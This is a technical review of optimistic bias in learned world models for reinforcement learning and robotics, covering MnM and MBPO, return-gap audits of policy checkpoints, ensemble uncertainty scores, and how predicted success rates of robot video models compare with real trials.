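For simulated robots, Eysenbach and colleagues trained neural networks and started every one-step imagined rollout from a stored real state. They tried longer rollouts on a drawer-opening task, and the results got worse. On three standard locomotion tasks, this deep version of MnM did about as well as MBPO. On manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, it often did better than both MBPO and soft actor-critic.

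Eysenbach and colleagues also plotted the learned values during training. On the drawer task, MBPO's values became very large, while MnM's were more stable. They take this as a sign that MBPO may be exploiting its model and that MnM avoids this. In another plot, MBPO's values peaked early and then fell. They interpret the peak as an overestimate that later training corrected.

Very large values are a good reason to suspect optimism. If the reward can't exceed 10 per step and γ is 0.99, no policy's return can exceed 1,000, so any estimate above that is too high. But the model may not be the cause. Sims and colleagues found exploding values even with perfect dynamics, and in MBPO's own comparison the model's returns tended to be too low.

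Stable values are weaker evidence that a forecast is right. The optimistic model in the two-outcome example predicts 2.5 however long it is trained, although the true average is 2.0. The text of the paper and its appendices never reports the deep version's imagined return alongside the real return of the same policy, so the size and even the sign of its return gap are unknown.

Pictures of the learned dynamics suggest that the model was optimistic. In a puck-pushing task with a robot arm, the model predicted that the puck would move toward the gripper before the gripper touched it. In HalfCheetah, the model made the robot more likely to stay upright after tripping.

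Both tasks have deterministic physics, so an ideal version of MnM would have learned the true dynamics exactly. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' limited capacity, which makes deterministic motion look random and lets the objective bias the model toward outcomes with higher returns. The puck's movement is a more serious error than overestimating the chance of a lucky outcome, because it can't happen in the real task, and a perfect classifier would penalize it without limit.

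A low average error doesn't rule out such mistakes. On the drawer task, three of five training runs produced models with a much lower squared error than a model trained only for accuracy. The other two runs seem not to have converged.

### The case for optimism

Eysenbach and colleagues argue that optimistic dynamics speed up exploration. Suppose a beginner policy reaches the goal in only 1% of real episodes, earning a return of 10 when it does and 0.1 otherwise. Under the best model, q*, it would reach the goal in about half of its imagined episodes. The policy would then see successes about 50 times as often, and could learn how to reach the goal long before it had many real successes. The same model would greatly overestimate the policy's average return, predicting about 5.1 when the true average is 0.2, even though it helps the policy learn.

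A transfer experiment gives this argument some support. It used the dynamics that MnM had learned for one goal in the grid to train Q-learning on three new goals. On two of them, Q-learning did about as well with these optimistic dynamics as with the true ones. On the third, a difficult goal whose route resembled the original one, it succeeded only with the optimistic dynamics.

MnM's guarantee depends on the correction in the policy's reward, which offsets the model's optimism. The deep version drops both the correction and the logarithm and trains the policy on the ordinary predicted reward, so the lower bound no longer applies. Eysenbach and colleagues say that combining optimistic dynamics with the original reward, as the deep version does, will overestimate the true return.

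They dropped the correction because it made results worse on the robot tasks. It penalizes the policy for going where the model is inaccurate, and an exploring agent often needs to go there. Dropping it makes sense if the goal is a high real return, and the real returns were good. But those returns support the deep version only as a practical method. They don't support the bound as an explanation of why it works.

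Dropping the logarithm also changes the model. Its training objective still favours next states in proportion to exp(V(s′)), but V(s′) is now a sum of ordinary rewards, as in VMBPO, so the amount of optimism depends on the scale of the rewards. If two outcomes have returns of 1 and 3, the ideal model gives the better one a probability of 88%. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, that probability rises to almost 100%, although the task is the same. Under q*, it would be 75% in both cases.

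Other methods have benefited from keeping the correction. Wei and colleagues report that the ratio p/q was crucial to the good results of *Discriminator Augmented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* in simulated driving. They report the same for Aligned Latent Models, which *Simplifying Model-based RL* (2022) introduced as a successor to MnM. Aligned Latent Models trains the policy, the model and a compressed representation of the observations on one objective, and the policy learns both to earn rewards and to stay where the model is accurate. Its value estimates were consistently too low, so a shared objective doesn't always produce optimistic forecasts. But the method differs from MnM in several other ways, so the low estimates may not come from the correction.

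### What to measure in these systems

The return gap should be measured under both the ordinary reward and the corrected one. A positive gap under the ordinary reward is not necessarily a fault, because optimizing the objective produces one. Under q*, the expected gap is the variance of the real returns divided by their average, which one can estimate by running the policy repeatedly from the same start state. If the real returns average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the expected gap is 4 points. If the measured gap were 30, the remaining 26 points would come from other errors.

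The corrected gap is the average total of r̃ over imagined rollouts minus the logarithm of the real return. If the gap is positive and too large to be chance, the bound has been violated. The gap is useful even when the policy doesn't train on r̃, because it shows whether the correction could have fixed the forecast.

If the bound fails, the most likely cause is the classifier, since the guarantee holds only if the classifier is as good as possible. Suppose that in the two-outcome example it gives every next state a 50% chance of being real. The correction is then always zero, and the score is 0.25 × log 1 + 0.75 × log 3. This corresponds to a return of 2.28, which is above the true average of 2.0, so the score is not a lower bound. Small errors also accumulate over a rollout. If the classifier overstates p/q by 5% at each of 50 undiscounted steps, the score corresponds to a return more than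 11 times as high as it should be.

Testing the classifier on stored data could miss this, for the same reason that validation error misses a model's errors. The classifier needs to be tested on transitions from the current policy. This involves running the policy in the real environment, using the model to generate another next state for each recorded state and action, and checking how well the classifier separates the real next states from the generated ones.

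Low accuracy can mean that the classifier is poor or that the model is nearly perfect. In the two-outcome example, even the best possible classifier would be right only 62.5% of the time. To tell these cases apart, one can train a fresh classifier on part of the new transitions and test both classifiers on the rest. If the fresh one is clearly more accurate, the old one was missing errors that it should have penalized.

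This test still covers only states that the policy reaches in the real environment. Longer imagined rollouts can enter states that the environment never produces, such as one where the puck has already drifted into the gripper. No real transitions exist from such states, so the classifier's scores there remain unchecked unless a simulator can start from them.

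## Checking the model where the policy relies on it most, since 2021

A gap between predicted and realized returns at the end of training shows that the model overestimates the final policy's return. Repeating the measurement on earlier versions of the policy shows when the gap appeared, and dividing the gap among the states the policy visits shows which predictions caused it.

### An audit of saved checkpoints

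1. Freeze the world model and save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals while it trains in that model.
2. Measure the imagined and the realized return of each checkpoint, with the same start states, horizon and discount.
3. Find the interval in which the two returns part.
4. Divide the gap among the states that the policy visits in reality.
5. Collect fresh real data in the states that contribute most, and measure their contributions again.

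Here is an invented series of four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Imagined return | Realized return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48 | +2 |
| 2 | 60 | 57 | +3 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| 4 | 95 | 45 | +50 |

The imagined return rises throughout, so a designer who looks only at the model will deploy checkpoint 4, which does worse in reality than checkpoint 1. Realized performance peaks at checkpoint 3, but the two returns diverge before that. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the model predicts an improvement of 20 points and the agent gets 3. The gap is therefore a warning sign even while the policy is still getting slightly better. Further optimization after checkpoint 3 lowers the realized return by 15 points, although the imagined return rises by 15.

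How reliable this pattern is depends on the number of real trials. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, and each checkpoint runs for 50 separate episodes, the 95% interval for the difference between two realized returns is about ±8 points. The drop from 60 to 45 is then clear, but checkpoints 2 and 3 may be equally good. The measured 60 is also probably slightly too high, because the designer picked the best of four results, so checkpoint 3 needs new trials.

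### Dividing the gap among states

The return-gap identity adds up errors over the states that the policy reaches in reality, so one can also split the sum by state. Take a real episode. From each state sₜ in it, run the policy in the model and record the forecast V̂(sₜ), the return that the model predicts from there on. The contribution of step t to the gap is

γᵗ × (V̂(sₜ) − rₜ − γV̂(sₜ₊₁))

If the forecast is 70, the agent then earns a reward of 1, and the forecast from the next state is 40, the part in brackets is 70 − 1 − 0.99 × 40 = 29.4. The forecast fell by far more than the reward explains, so the model overestimated what this action would lead to. In a random environment, a single drop may be bad luck, but luck averages out over many episodes. Over a complete episode, the contributions add up to the first forecast minus the return the agent got, so the method accounts for the whole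 gap.

Suppose that the 50-point gap of checkpoint 4 divides as follows, with γ = 0.99:

| Where the robot is | Share of discounted time | Average error per step | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 70% | 0.05 | 3.5 |
| Doorway | 20% | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Against the wall | 10% | 4.45 | 44.5 |

The robot spends a tenth of its time against the wall, and 89% of the gap comes from there.

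With many regions instead of three, picking the largest contributor brings back the optimizer's curse. If 100 regions each contribute 0.5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2, the largest estimate will be about 5.5. The audit therefore ends by retesting the chosen region on fresh episodes, where its estimate will average about 0.5.

The division covers only states the policy actually reaches. A robot that gets stuck at the wall never enters the room behind it, so the model's errors about that room go undetected until the robot finds another way in.

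### Uncertainty scores when real trials are scarce

Each checkpoint needs its own real trials, which can be slow, costly or dangerous. Developers often use a score of the model's uncertainty instead. They train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. Some methods that learn from a fixed dataset, such as MOPO and MOReL, subtract a multiple of such a score from the predicted reward to keep the policy out of uncertain regions.

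In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six scores on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In an ordinary first test, they trained models on one dataset and checked whether the scores tracked prediction error on datasets from other policies.

They then tested the scores on the states that policy optimization itself leads to:

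1. They trained policies inside the models for 500 iterations, without any penalty for uncertainty.
2. They compared each policy's predicted return with its true return and kept the five policies that the model overrated most.
3. They ran these policies in the model and recorded every score at every step.
4. They set the physics simulator to each imagined state, applied the same action, and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

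The last step can check even states that occur only in imagination, which is impossible on a physical robot.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the true squared error. A value of 1 means the score ranks all predictions correctly, and 0 means it is uninformative.

| Score | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
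|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise level any network predicts | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best overall, and the sixth score, the ensemble variance, did about as well. The ensemble variance is the average noise variance that the networks predict plus the variance of their mean predictions. For example, if five networks predict mean positions of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, each with a noise variance of 1, the ensemble variance is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

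On HalfCheetah, the three best uncertainty scores in the table were clearly less informative for policies that exploited the model than for other datasets, though they remained informative on Hopper. A developer who validates an uncertainty score on recorded data may therefore trust it too much once a policy has trained against the model. Lu and colleagues call for better scores for this case.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could detect large errors. Errors usually grew with rollout length, but within a single rollout they came in spikes, and the predictions could become accurate again afterward. In a test of finding the largest 1% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation ranked one of these errors above a smaller one 93% of the time. Its average precision was 0.25, so very roughly a quarter of the steps it flagged were among the largest errors, compared with 1% for random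 flagging. This is good enough for choosing which steps to retest, although most flagged steps will be false alarms.

Distance from the training data is a less reliable guide to prediction error. In one Hopper rollout, the error spiked in a state that closely resembled the training data, while predictions in unfamiliar states were accurate.

An uncertainty score can't replace the return gap, because it may show that a prediction is probably wrong but not whether the error favours the policy. The scores also don't entirely remove the need for real trials. Lu and colleagues raised MOPO's average performance from 34.2 to 65.2 with the best settings for each of 12 datasets. They appear to have used true returns to find these settings, since they hope future methods will be able to assess an agent without querying the environment.

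### Networks that agree and are wrong

The main weakness of an ensemble is that all its members can make the same mistake. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) raises this concern about models that predict human ratings of text, because their ensembles may lack diversity. The concern applies to world models too, because their ensemble members usually share a dataset and a network design.

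Suppose five networks each make errors with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the predictions have a spread of about 10, and the error of their average has a standard deviation of 4.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the spread falls to about 3, but the standard deviation of the average's error rises to 9.6. The ensemble looks more reliable in the second case, although its typical error is more than twice as large.

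In the wall example, the recorded data might contain no pushes against walls. All five networks may then learn that pushing forward always moves the robot forward. They all predict that it will pass through the wall, so the penalty is close to zero where the model is most wrong. Bastani and colleagues' second model failed in the same way.

Low disagreement among the models in an ensemble is weak evidence that their prediction is right. If only 40 real trials are possible, it makes sense to run some where disagreement is high and the rest at randomly chosen steps of the policy's rollouts, including steps where the models agree.

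### Failures the model knows but rarely shows

A model may also seem optimistic because too few rollouts were sampled from it. If it gives a plan a 5% chance of spilling the coffee, a set of ten imagined rollouts will include no spills about 60% of the time.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for such outcomes deliberately. Their method works on diffusion models, which generate a video by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. For a given scene and action sequence, the starting noise determines the video. The user describes an event in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". A second model, which interprets images and text, scores whether the video shows the event, and the method adjusts the noise to raise that score. The method also keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because unusual noise produces impossible videos.

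The researchers first tested this on a simulated toy car with known dynamics. At each time step, the car had a 20% chance of turning the opposite way from the command. For 5,000 starting points and action sequences, they calculated whether the car could enter a forbidden circle, then checked whether the steered model predicted that it would. The steered model predicted most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms. Drawing ten random samples per sequence often missed possible failures. Without the term that keeps the noise ordinary, the steering method predicted many impossible failures.

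The test checks whether an outcome is possible, not how likely it is. A failure that requires ten particular steering reversals in a row counts as possible, although its chance is about one in ten million. The share of steered videos that show a failure therefore doesn't measure how often failures happen, and subtracting it from a real success rate doesn't give a return gap.

Seo and colleagues also tried optimistic steering on the toy car. This direction is at least as useful for auditing optimistic bias, because a model that can produce a success that is impossible in the true system contains an error that a policy could exploit.

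In robot manipulation, the researchers used 100 recorded action sequences that had failed in reality. The model reproduced 94% of these failures with steering, compared with 54% with random sampling on the same computing budget. Because every sequence had failed, the test could not measure the false-alarm rate.

Steering can't produce outcomes the model has never learned. A driving model trained on data without collisions did not generate any, even when steered toward them. When steering finds no failure, the action may be safe, or the model may not have learned the danger. The method is also slow, since current video models take several minutes for each imagined rollout.

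### Repairing transitions with preferences

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using human judgement to repair faulty predictions found by an audit, instead of the obvious approach of collecting real data where they occur. People can easily see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, even if they couldn't operate the robot themselves.

An annotator compares two imagined rollouts and picks the more physically realistic one. Asking which is better at the task could make matters worse, because the rollout that goes through the wall reaches the goal sooner. Training then makes the model assign a higher probability to the preferred rollout. If ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the log-probabilities that the model gives to the two rollouts, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first is

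1/(1 + exp(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀))

With ℓ₀ = −4 and ℓ₁ = −6, this is 88%. RENEW concentrates the comparisons on rollouts from states where an ensemble disagrees.

In 10 × 10 mazes, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2% with 1,600 labels. The same number of labels on uniformly chosen start states gave 93.2%. In 20 × 20 mazes, RENEW reached 94.9% and uniform selection reached 93.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved the pretrained model, while labels on uniformly chosen start states made it worse.

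In these experiments, a program rather than human annotators supplied the labels by comparing the rollouts with the true dynamics, so the results show what error-free judgements can achieve. Each label also carries little information. A model learned from scratch needed about a million labels to match one trained on roughly 1,000 recorded transitions.

The main results also measure accuracy and uncertainty rather than returns, and the imagined rollouts used random actions instead of an optimized policy's, so the results don't show how much RENEW reduces a return gap. Choosing comparisons by disagreement also has the weakness described above, because few labels are collected where all the networks make the same error. For an audit, it would be better to generate the rollouts with the checkpoint whose return gap needs explaining.

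### Task progress and faithfulness to actions

A robot video model can make a favourable prediction that is wrong in a way the task score doesn't detect. For example, the video might show a bin being emptied while the arm doesn't follow the policy's commands. Training on this rollout would teach the policy that its commands empty the bin, when in reality they would do something else.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a test called WorldEcho, which contains 1,750 action sequences for 50 simulated tasks. The sequences include expert demonstrations, slightly altered expert actions, expert actions replayed from a different starting state, actions of learned policies, and samples of the robot's feasible actions. The simulator executes each sequence, and the test compares the path of the robot's hands with their path in the generated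 video. Videos in which the arm blurs or disappears receive a fixed penalty.

All six models trained only on expert demonstrations did worse on the other actions, with errors 0.022 to 0.048 metres higher, including the penalty. Retraining on a wider range of actions, including those of learned policies, lowered the overall error of all six. Motus's error, for example, fell from 0.071 to 0.037. The new training data contained the same kinds of actions as the test, so these gains may not extend to new kinds of behaviour.

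Chen and colleagues used imagined rollouts to improve a policy, keeping only those that passed two filters, one for progress on the task and one for consistency with the actions. With their own model, 553 of 3,000 rollouts passed in the first round and 365 in the second. With an earlier model trained on expert data, 452 and 323 passed. On the simulated bin task, the policy's success rate rose from 52% to 65% with their model and to 57% with the earlier one.

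Filtering for progress alone would select rollouts by their predicted success, which favours the model's optimistic errors. The action filter removes some of these errors, but it can't catch every false success because it checks only the arm's motion. The arm may follow its commands exactly while the model wrongly predicts that the gripper has caught the cup.

### Retraining on the policy's own rollouts

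A policy that trains in a fixed model drifts away from the model's data, toward states where the model's errors raise its predicted return. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists continued real experience as a practical requirement for such models, along with uncertainty estimates and short rollouts.

Retraining on the new policy's real rollouts corrects many of these errors, but it also changes what the next gap measures. Suppose a designer adds the real episodes from checkpoint 4 to the training data, retrains the model, and then trains a new policy in it. The numbers are again invented:

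| Model | Policy | Imagined return | Realized return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Checkpoint 4 | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Retrained | Checkpoint 4 | 47 | 45 | +2 |
| Retrained | New policy | 78 | 66 | +12 |

The gap of 2 shows that the model has learned what checkpoint 4 does, but not that the optimistic bias is gone. Checkpoint 4 is now a comparison policy, because it supplied some of the retrained model's data and never trained in that model. The new policy could exploit the retrained model, so its gap of 12 is the one to compare with the original 50.

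In methods that alternate between acting and retraining, such as MBPO, the gap between predicted and realized returns is best measured after the policy has trained but before its new episodes enter the model's training data. Measuring after the model is updated makes the gap look too small, because retraining may already have corrected some of the errors the policy exploited. Real episodes used for retraining also can't serve as an independent test, so some have to be kept out of the training set.

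If the gap shrinks over several rounds, the model may be improving, or the policy may have stopped changing, so that the model keeps receiving data from the same states. Training a policy from scratch in the latest model helps distinguish between the two, because it may find errors that the current policy never approaches. Running the original comparison policy in each new model also helps, because retraining can worsen predictions that used to be right, as the uniformly chosen labels did in Sokoban.

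## Predicted and real success rates of robot policies, 2025–2026

Robotics groups now use world models to evaluate policies as well as to train them, because real tests are slow. Evaluating the robot policy OpenVLA, for example, took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials (cited in Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *GigaWorld-1*). A world model could replace much of that work if its predicted success rates matched the real ones. Researchers check this by running the same policies in the model and on a robot. The return gap is the predicted success rate minus the real one.

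### From a start image to a score

A typical evaluation works like this:

1. The world model and the policy both receive a camera image of the starting scene. The policy also receives an instruction, such as to put a banana into a basket.
2. The policy outputs a short sequence of actions, and the world model generates the next few video frames from them.
3. The policy receives the generated frames and chooses its next actions. This repeats until the episode ends.
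4. A person or a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, watches the video and decides whether the task succeeded.

The predicted success rate is the share of videos that pass. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, WMBench, a complete episode is a chain of 20 to 30 generated segments, so errors can accumulate.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *WorldEval*, replaced the actions in step 2 with the policy's internal representation of them, taken just before the policy outputs a movement. They fine-tuned a video generator with 14 billion parameters on 1,400 real robot trajectories. They then used Gemini 2.0 to answer a yes-or-no question about each generated video, such as whether the apple is on the plate. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.94 with the policy's own representation and negative with two other encodings of the actions.

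### Dynamics, judge and start images

A predicted success rate can be too high because the video is wrong, the judge is wrong, or the imagined trials start from easier scenes than the real ones.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) link inaccurate videos to the training data. Robot video models learn mostly from human demonstrations, which mostly show successful attempts. The researchers trained one model on six hours of demonstrations and another on six hours of autonomous play, in which a vision-language model proposed tasks and a robot policy attempted them. The two models' image errors differed by only 2% on clips of successful attempts, but the play-trained model's error was 18% lower on missed grasps and 13% lower on slipping objects. The most common mistake of the models trained on human data was "hallucinated success", in which the video shows the task succeeding although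 the real robot failed.

The models that judge generated videos also make mistakes. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to score each video from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or 3 means that the video shows the same outcome as the real trial, and a score of 0 or 1 means that it shows the wrong one. Within each of these pairs of scores, the higher one means that the video is more faithful to the trial. On more than 5,000 videos, the judge matched the human score 87.8% of the time and was within one level 99.2% of the time. A judge that is off by one level can still mistake a wrong outcome (1) for a right one (2). The scale also can't reveal optimism, because videos that falsely show success get the same scores as videos that falsely show failure.

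Vision-language models not tuned for the job may do worse. Ma and colleagues prompted one to rate how realistically the robot and objects interacted, and its ratings correlated at −0.11 with the human scores. Yin and colleagues used such models to provide rewards during training and found that their false predictions often destabilized training.

Start images matter because nobody can reset a physical scene exactly, and because studies often run more imagined trials than real ones. If the extra imagined trials start from other scenes, the predicted and real success rates come from different tests.

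One can separate the three sources by changing one thing at a time, as in this invented example:

| Trials | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined, from all available start images | Automatic | 82% |
| Imagined, from the start images of the real trials | Automatic | 78% |
| The same imagined videos | People | 70% |
| Real | People | 60% |

Of the total gap of 22 points, 4 come from the start images, 8 from the judge and 10 from the dynamics.

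Judges need a rule for videos that show impossible events, such as a banana jumping into the basket by itself. Discarding flawed videos can also introduce bias. Li and colleagues saw deformed objects and other artefacts especially with weak policies, so most of the discarded videos might otherwise have counted as failures.

### What each measure misses

Let x be a policy's real success rate and y its predicted one. Researchers summarize the agreement over several policies in different ways:

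- *Pearson correlation* (r) measures how closely the points (x, y) follow a straight line. It is 1 for any rising line, whatever its height or slope.
- *Rank correlation* does the same for the policies' ranks. It ignores how far apart the policies are, so swapping two nearly equal policies costs as much as swapping two very different neighbours.
- *Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) takes that distance into account. For each policy, one looks at all the policies that the model places on the wrong side of it and takes the largest difference in real success rate. MMRV is the average of these maxima, and 0 means a perfect order.
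- *Mean absolute error* is the average size of y − x. It shows how wrong the predictions are but not in which direction.
- *Signed mean error* is the average of y − x, which is the return gap averaged over policies. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out.
- *A reliability curve* groups trials by predicted success rate and plots the real rate of each group. It shows where the predictions are too high, but each group needs many trials.

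Three invented models show how these measures can disagree about the same four policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D | r | Rank correlation | MMRV | Absolute error | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | | | | | |
| Uniform model | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| Flattened model | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 | +30 |
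| Shuffled model | 30% | 10% | 70% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 20 | 0 |

The uniform model overrates every policy by 20 points, and the flattened model overrates policy A by 45 points and policy D by 15. Both models score perfectly on all three ranking measures.

The shuffled model's signed errors average zero over the four policies, but a designer who trusts it will pick policy C, which has a predicted success rate of 70% and a real one of 50%. This 20-point overestimate for the chosen policy is another example of the optimizer's curse.

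Correlation also depends on which policies are compared. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, r will be about 0.95 when the real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, but about 0.45 when theirs is 5 points. A high correlation across very good and very bad policies therefore doesn't mean that the model's predictions are accurate enough to choose between two similar checkpoints.

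### The published comparisons

In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) further trained Ctrl-World, an existing robot video model, on its own long rollouts. In each round, the model generated 16 continuations of the same imagined history and was trained to favour those closest to the real video. They then used the original and the retrained model to grade three policies on three tasks, scoring partial progress rather than success. Putting a banana in a box, for example, has five steps (reaching, grasping, lifting, moving close and placing), so a robot that lifts the banana and then drops it scores 60%.

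The reported correlations for two other systems are 0.983 (HF-WM) and 0.97 (WoVR+). The table also includes *DreamTrue*, whose "real" trials took place in a simulator.

| World model | Policies | Real trials | Imagined trials | Correlation | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldEval | 4 | over 1,000 in total | – | 0.942, average of three tasks | – |
| PlayWorld | 18 | 20 per policy | 50 per policy | 0.877 | – |
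| Ctrl-World | 3 on 3 tasks | 5 per task and policy | 11 per task and policy | 0.796 | too high |
| Ctrl-World with further training | 3 on 3 tasks | 5 per task and policy | 11 per task and policy | 0.822 | too high |
| GigaWorld-1's rivals | several checkpoints, 4 tasks | – | – | – | often too high |
| HF-WM | 6 | 540 evaluations in total | – | 0.983 | – |
| WoVR+ | 6 task-policy pairs | – | – | 0.97 | – |
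| DreamTrue | 4 | 240, simulated | 240 | – | +0.42 points |

DreamTrue's is the only signed error in the table with a number. For HF-WM, the 540 evaluations are the study's total.

A higher correlation can be weaker evidence if it is computed from fewer points. A correlation of 0.94 from four policies has an approximate 95% interval from −0.2 to almost 1, and one of 0.97 from six points has an interval from 0.74 to almost 1. Yin and colleagues' correlation of 0.877 has an interval from 0.69 to 0.95 if it was computed from one point for each of their 18 policies.

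Their result may be close to the best possible. With 20 real trials per policy, each real success rate is uncertain by up to about 22 points either way. If the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, a model that reproduced every true rate exactly would still reach a correlation of only about 0.9, because chance affects both the real and the imagined trials.

For comparison, Li and colleagues tested policies on three tasks in a conventional physics simulator, using the same type of robot and making the simulated images look more realistic. The simulator had an average correlation of 0.41 with the real results and an MMRV of 0.261, compared with 0.94 and 0.044 for WorldEval. WorldEval did nearly as well in an office, a living room and a kitchen, none of which appeared in the policies' training data.

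WorldEval can also be too pessimistic. Its video generator was trained on the internal representations of fully trained policies, so it produces worse videos from those of a half-trained policy. A half-trained policy may therefore score low partly because of the worse video. In one test, a policy made the real robot raise both arms dangerously, and the generated video broke down into a mosaic. Li and colleagues suggest using such breakdowns as a safety alarm. But a breakdown indicates unfamiliar input, so the alarm could miss dangerous movements that resemble the training data.

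Bardhan and colleagues' experiment is the clearest real example of ranking measures missing optimistic bias. The further training reduced MMRV from 0.053 to 0.006, which means the model ranked the policies almost perfectly. The new videos were also closer to the real ones in about 98% of paired comparisons. Yet both before and after this training, the model tended to make the tasks easier for the policies than they were in reality.

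The same experiment is weak evidence that the further training improved the grading. If the correlation of 0.822 covers all nine combinations of task and policy, its 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.96, which is too wide to distinguish it from 0.796. The real success rates are also imprecise, because each combination had only five real trials.

Ma and colleagues found that several models from a public competition often overestimated success. They suggest the generated videos look plausible but don't penalize poor actions enough. Their own model's predictions were closer to the real success rates, but they still list video models' optimistic bias about failed contacts as an open problem.

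### DreamTrue and the policies that fail

As the first section described, DreamTrue's baseline model was most optimistic about failing policies. Its best-fitting line, y = 0.919x + 0.087, gives these predictions:

| True success rate | Baseline's prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.9% | +7.9 points |
| 50% | 54.7% | +4.7 points |
| 90% | 91.4% | +1.4 points |

The weakest policy's success rate nearly doubles, while the strongest policy's hardly changes.

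A simple mechanism would produce almost the same line. If the model turns a fixed share f of all failures into successes and gets every real success right, then

y = x + f × (1 − x)

With f = 0.087, this gives y = 0.913x + 0.087. In 100 trials, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time fails 90 times, and about 8 of those failures would look like successes. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time fails only 10 times, so about one failure would look like a success. This matches the false successes after failed grasps in the baseline's videos, although the line alone can't show whether every type of failure is equally likely to turn into a success.

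Such a model underestimates progress. If training raises a policy's real success rate from 10% to 90%, the baseline's prediction rises from 18% to 91%, an improvement of 73 or 74 points instead of 80. But this assumes f stays fixed. A policy that trains inside the model gets rewarded for false successes, so it can learn to fail in ways that the model scores as success. The gap between its predicted and real success rates could then be far larger than the line predicts.

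DreamTrue's own model has a signed error of +0.42 points and an absolute error of 7.08 points. If the 240 trajectories divide evenly among the 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, each combination has ten, and one misjudged trajectory changes its predicted success rate by 10 points. The signed error would then mean that the model predicted one success too many across all 240 trajectories. The absolute error would mean that it predicted a total of 9 too many in some combinations and a total of 8 too few in others.

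With so few trajectories, the signed error is uncertain by at least ±3 points, so it is compatible with a small bias in either direction. The comparison also used a simulator as its ground truth, which means it measures how well the model reproduces the simulator, including any errors in how the simulator represents real robots.

### Policies that trained in the model

Li, Yin and Bardhan and their colleagues computed their correlations with comparison policies, which had not trained inside the model that graded them.

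Yin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning inside a world model to improve policies that had learned from ten demonstrations or fewer, then tested checkpoints in 20 real trials each. Training in the play-trained model raised real success rates by up to 65%. In the model trained on demonstrations, the gains were smaller and training became unstable. The policy exploited failures that the model didn't detect, and its real success rate fell. Some of its actions made no sense in reality but earned a high reward in the model.

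A policy can still improve by training on rollouts from an optimistic model. Bardhan and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on 50 rollouts from each version of their model and tested it in 20 real trials of picking up blocks. Average progress rose from 35% to 56% with the original Ctrl-World and to 67% with the further-trained version, although both versions had made tasks too easy in the earlier comparison.

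### Tracking calibration over time

An agent that keeps acting in the real world can check its predictions continuously. A video model doesn't usually output a probability of success, but generating many videos of the same plan from the same start image and counting the successes gives an estimate. If the plan succeeds in 40 out of 50 videos, the predicted probability is 80%.

1. Before each run, and so before the model can train on the outcome, store the predicted probability, the start image and the version of the model.
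2. Record why the plan was run: because the agent selected it for its high prediction, or because a random draw picked it from the candidates.
3. Run the plan and record whether it succeeded, using the same definition of success as for the videos.
4. After each batch, average the predicted probabilities, subtract the real success rate, and do this separately for selected and random plans.
5. When enough trials have accumulated, draw a reliability curve for each group.

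Here is an invented record with 200 trials per group in each batch:

| Batch | Random plans, predicted | Random plans, real | Gap | Selected plans, predicted | Selected plans, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48% | +2 | 80% | 77% | +3 |
| 2 | 51% | 50% | +1 | 87% | 75% | +12 |
| 3 | 51% | 50% | +1 | 93% | 71% | +22 |

The model stays well calibrated for random plans, but its predictions for selected plans become far too high. Averaging all 400 trials in batch 3 would give a gap of about 12 points and hide that it comes from the selected plans. If a new camera or different lighting had made the model worse in general, the gap for random plans would probably have changed too. With 200 trials per group, the rise from +3 to +12 is only just larger than chance would explain, but the rise to +22 is clear.

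Part of the gap for selected plans can come from generating too few videos. Suppose the agent compares ten plans that all have a true success rate of 80%, using 50 videos for each. Even with a perfect model, the best-looking plan will seem about 8 points better than it is. Generating new videos for the selected plan removes this part of the gap. The remaining gap comes from the model or the judge.

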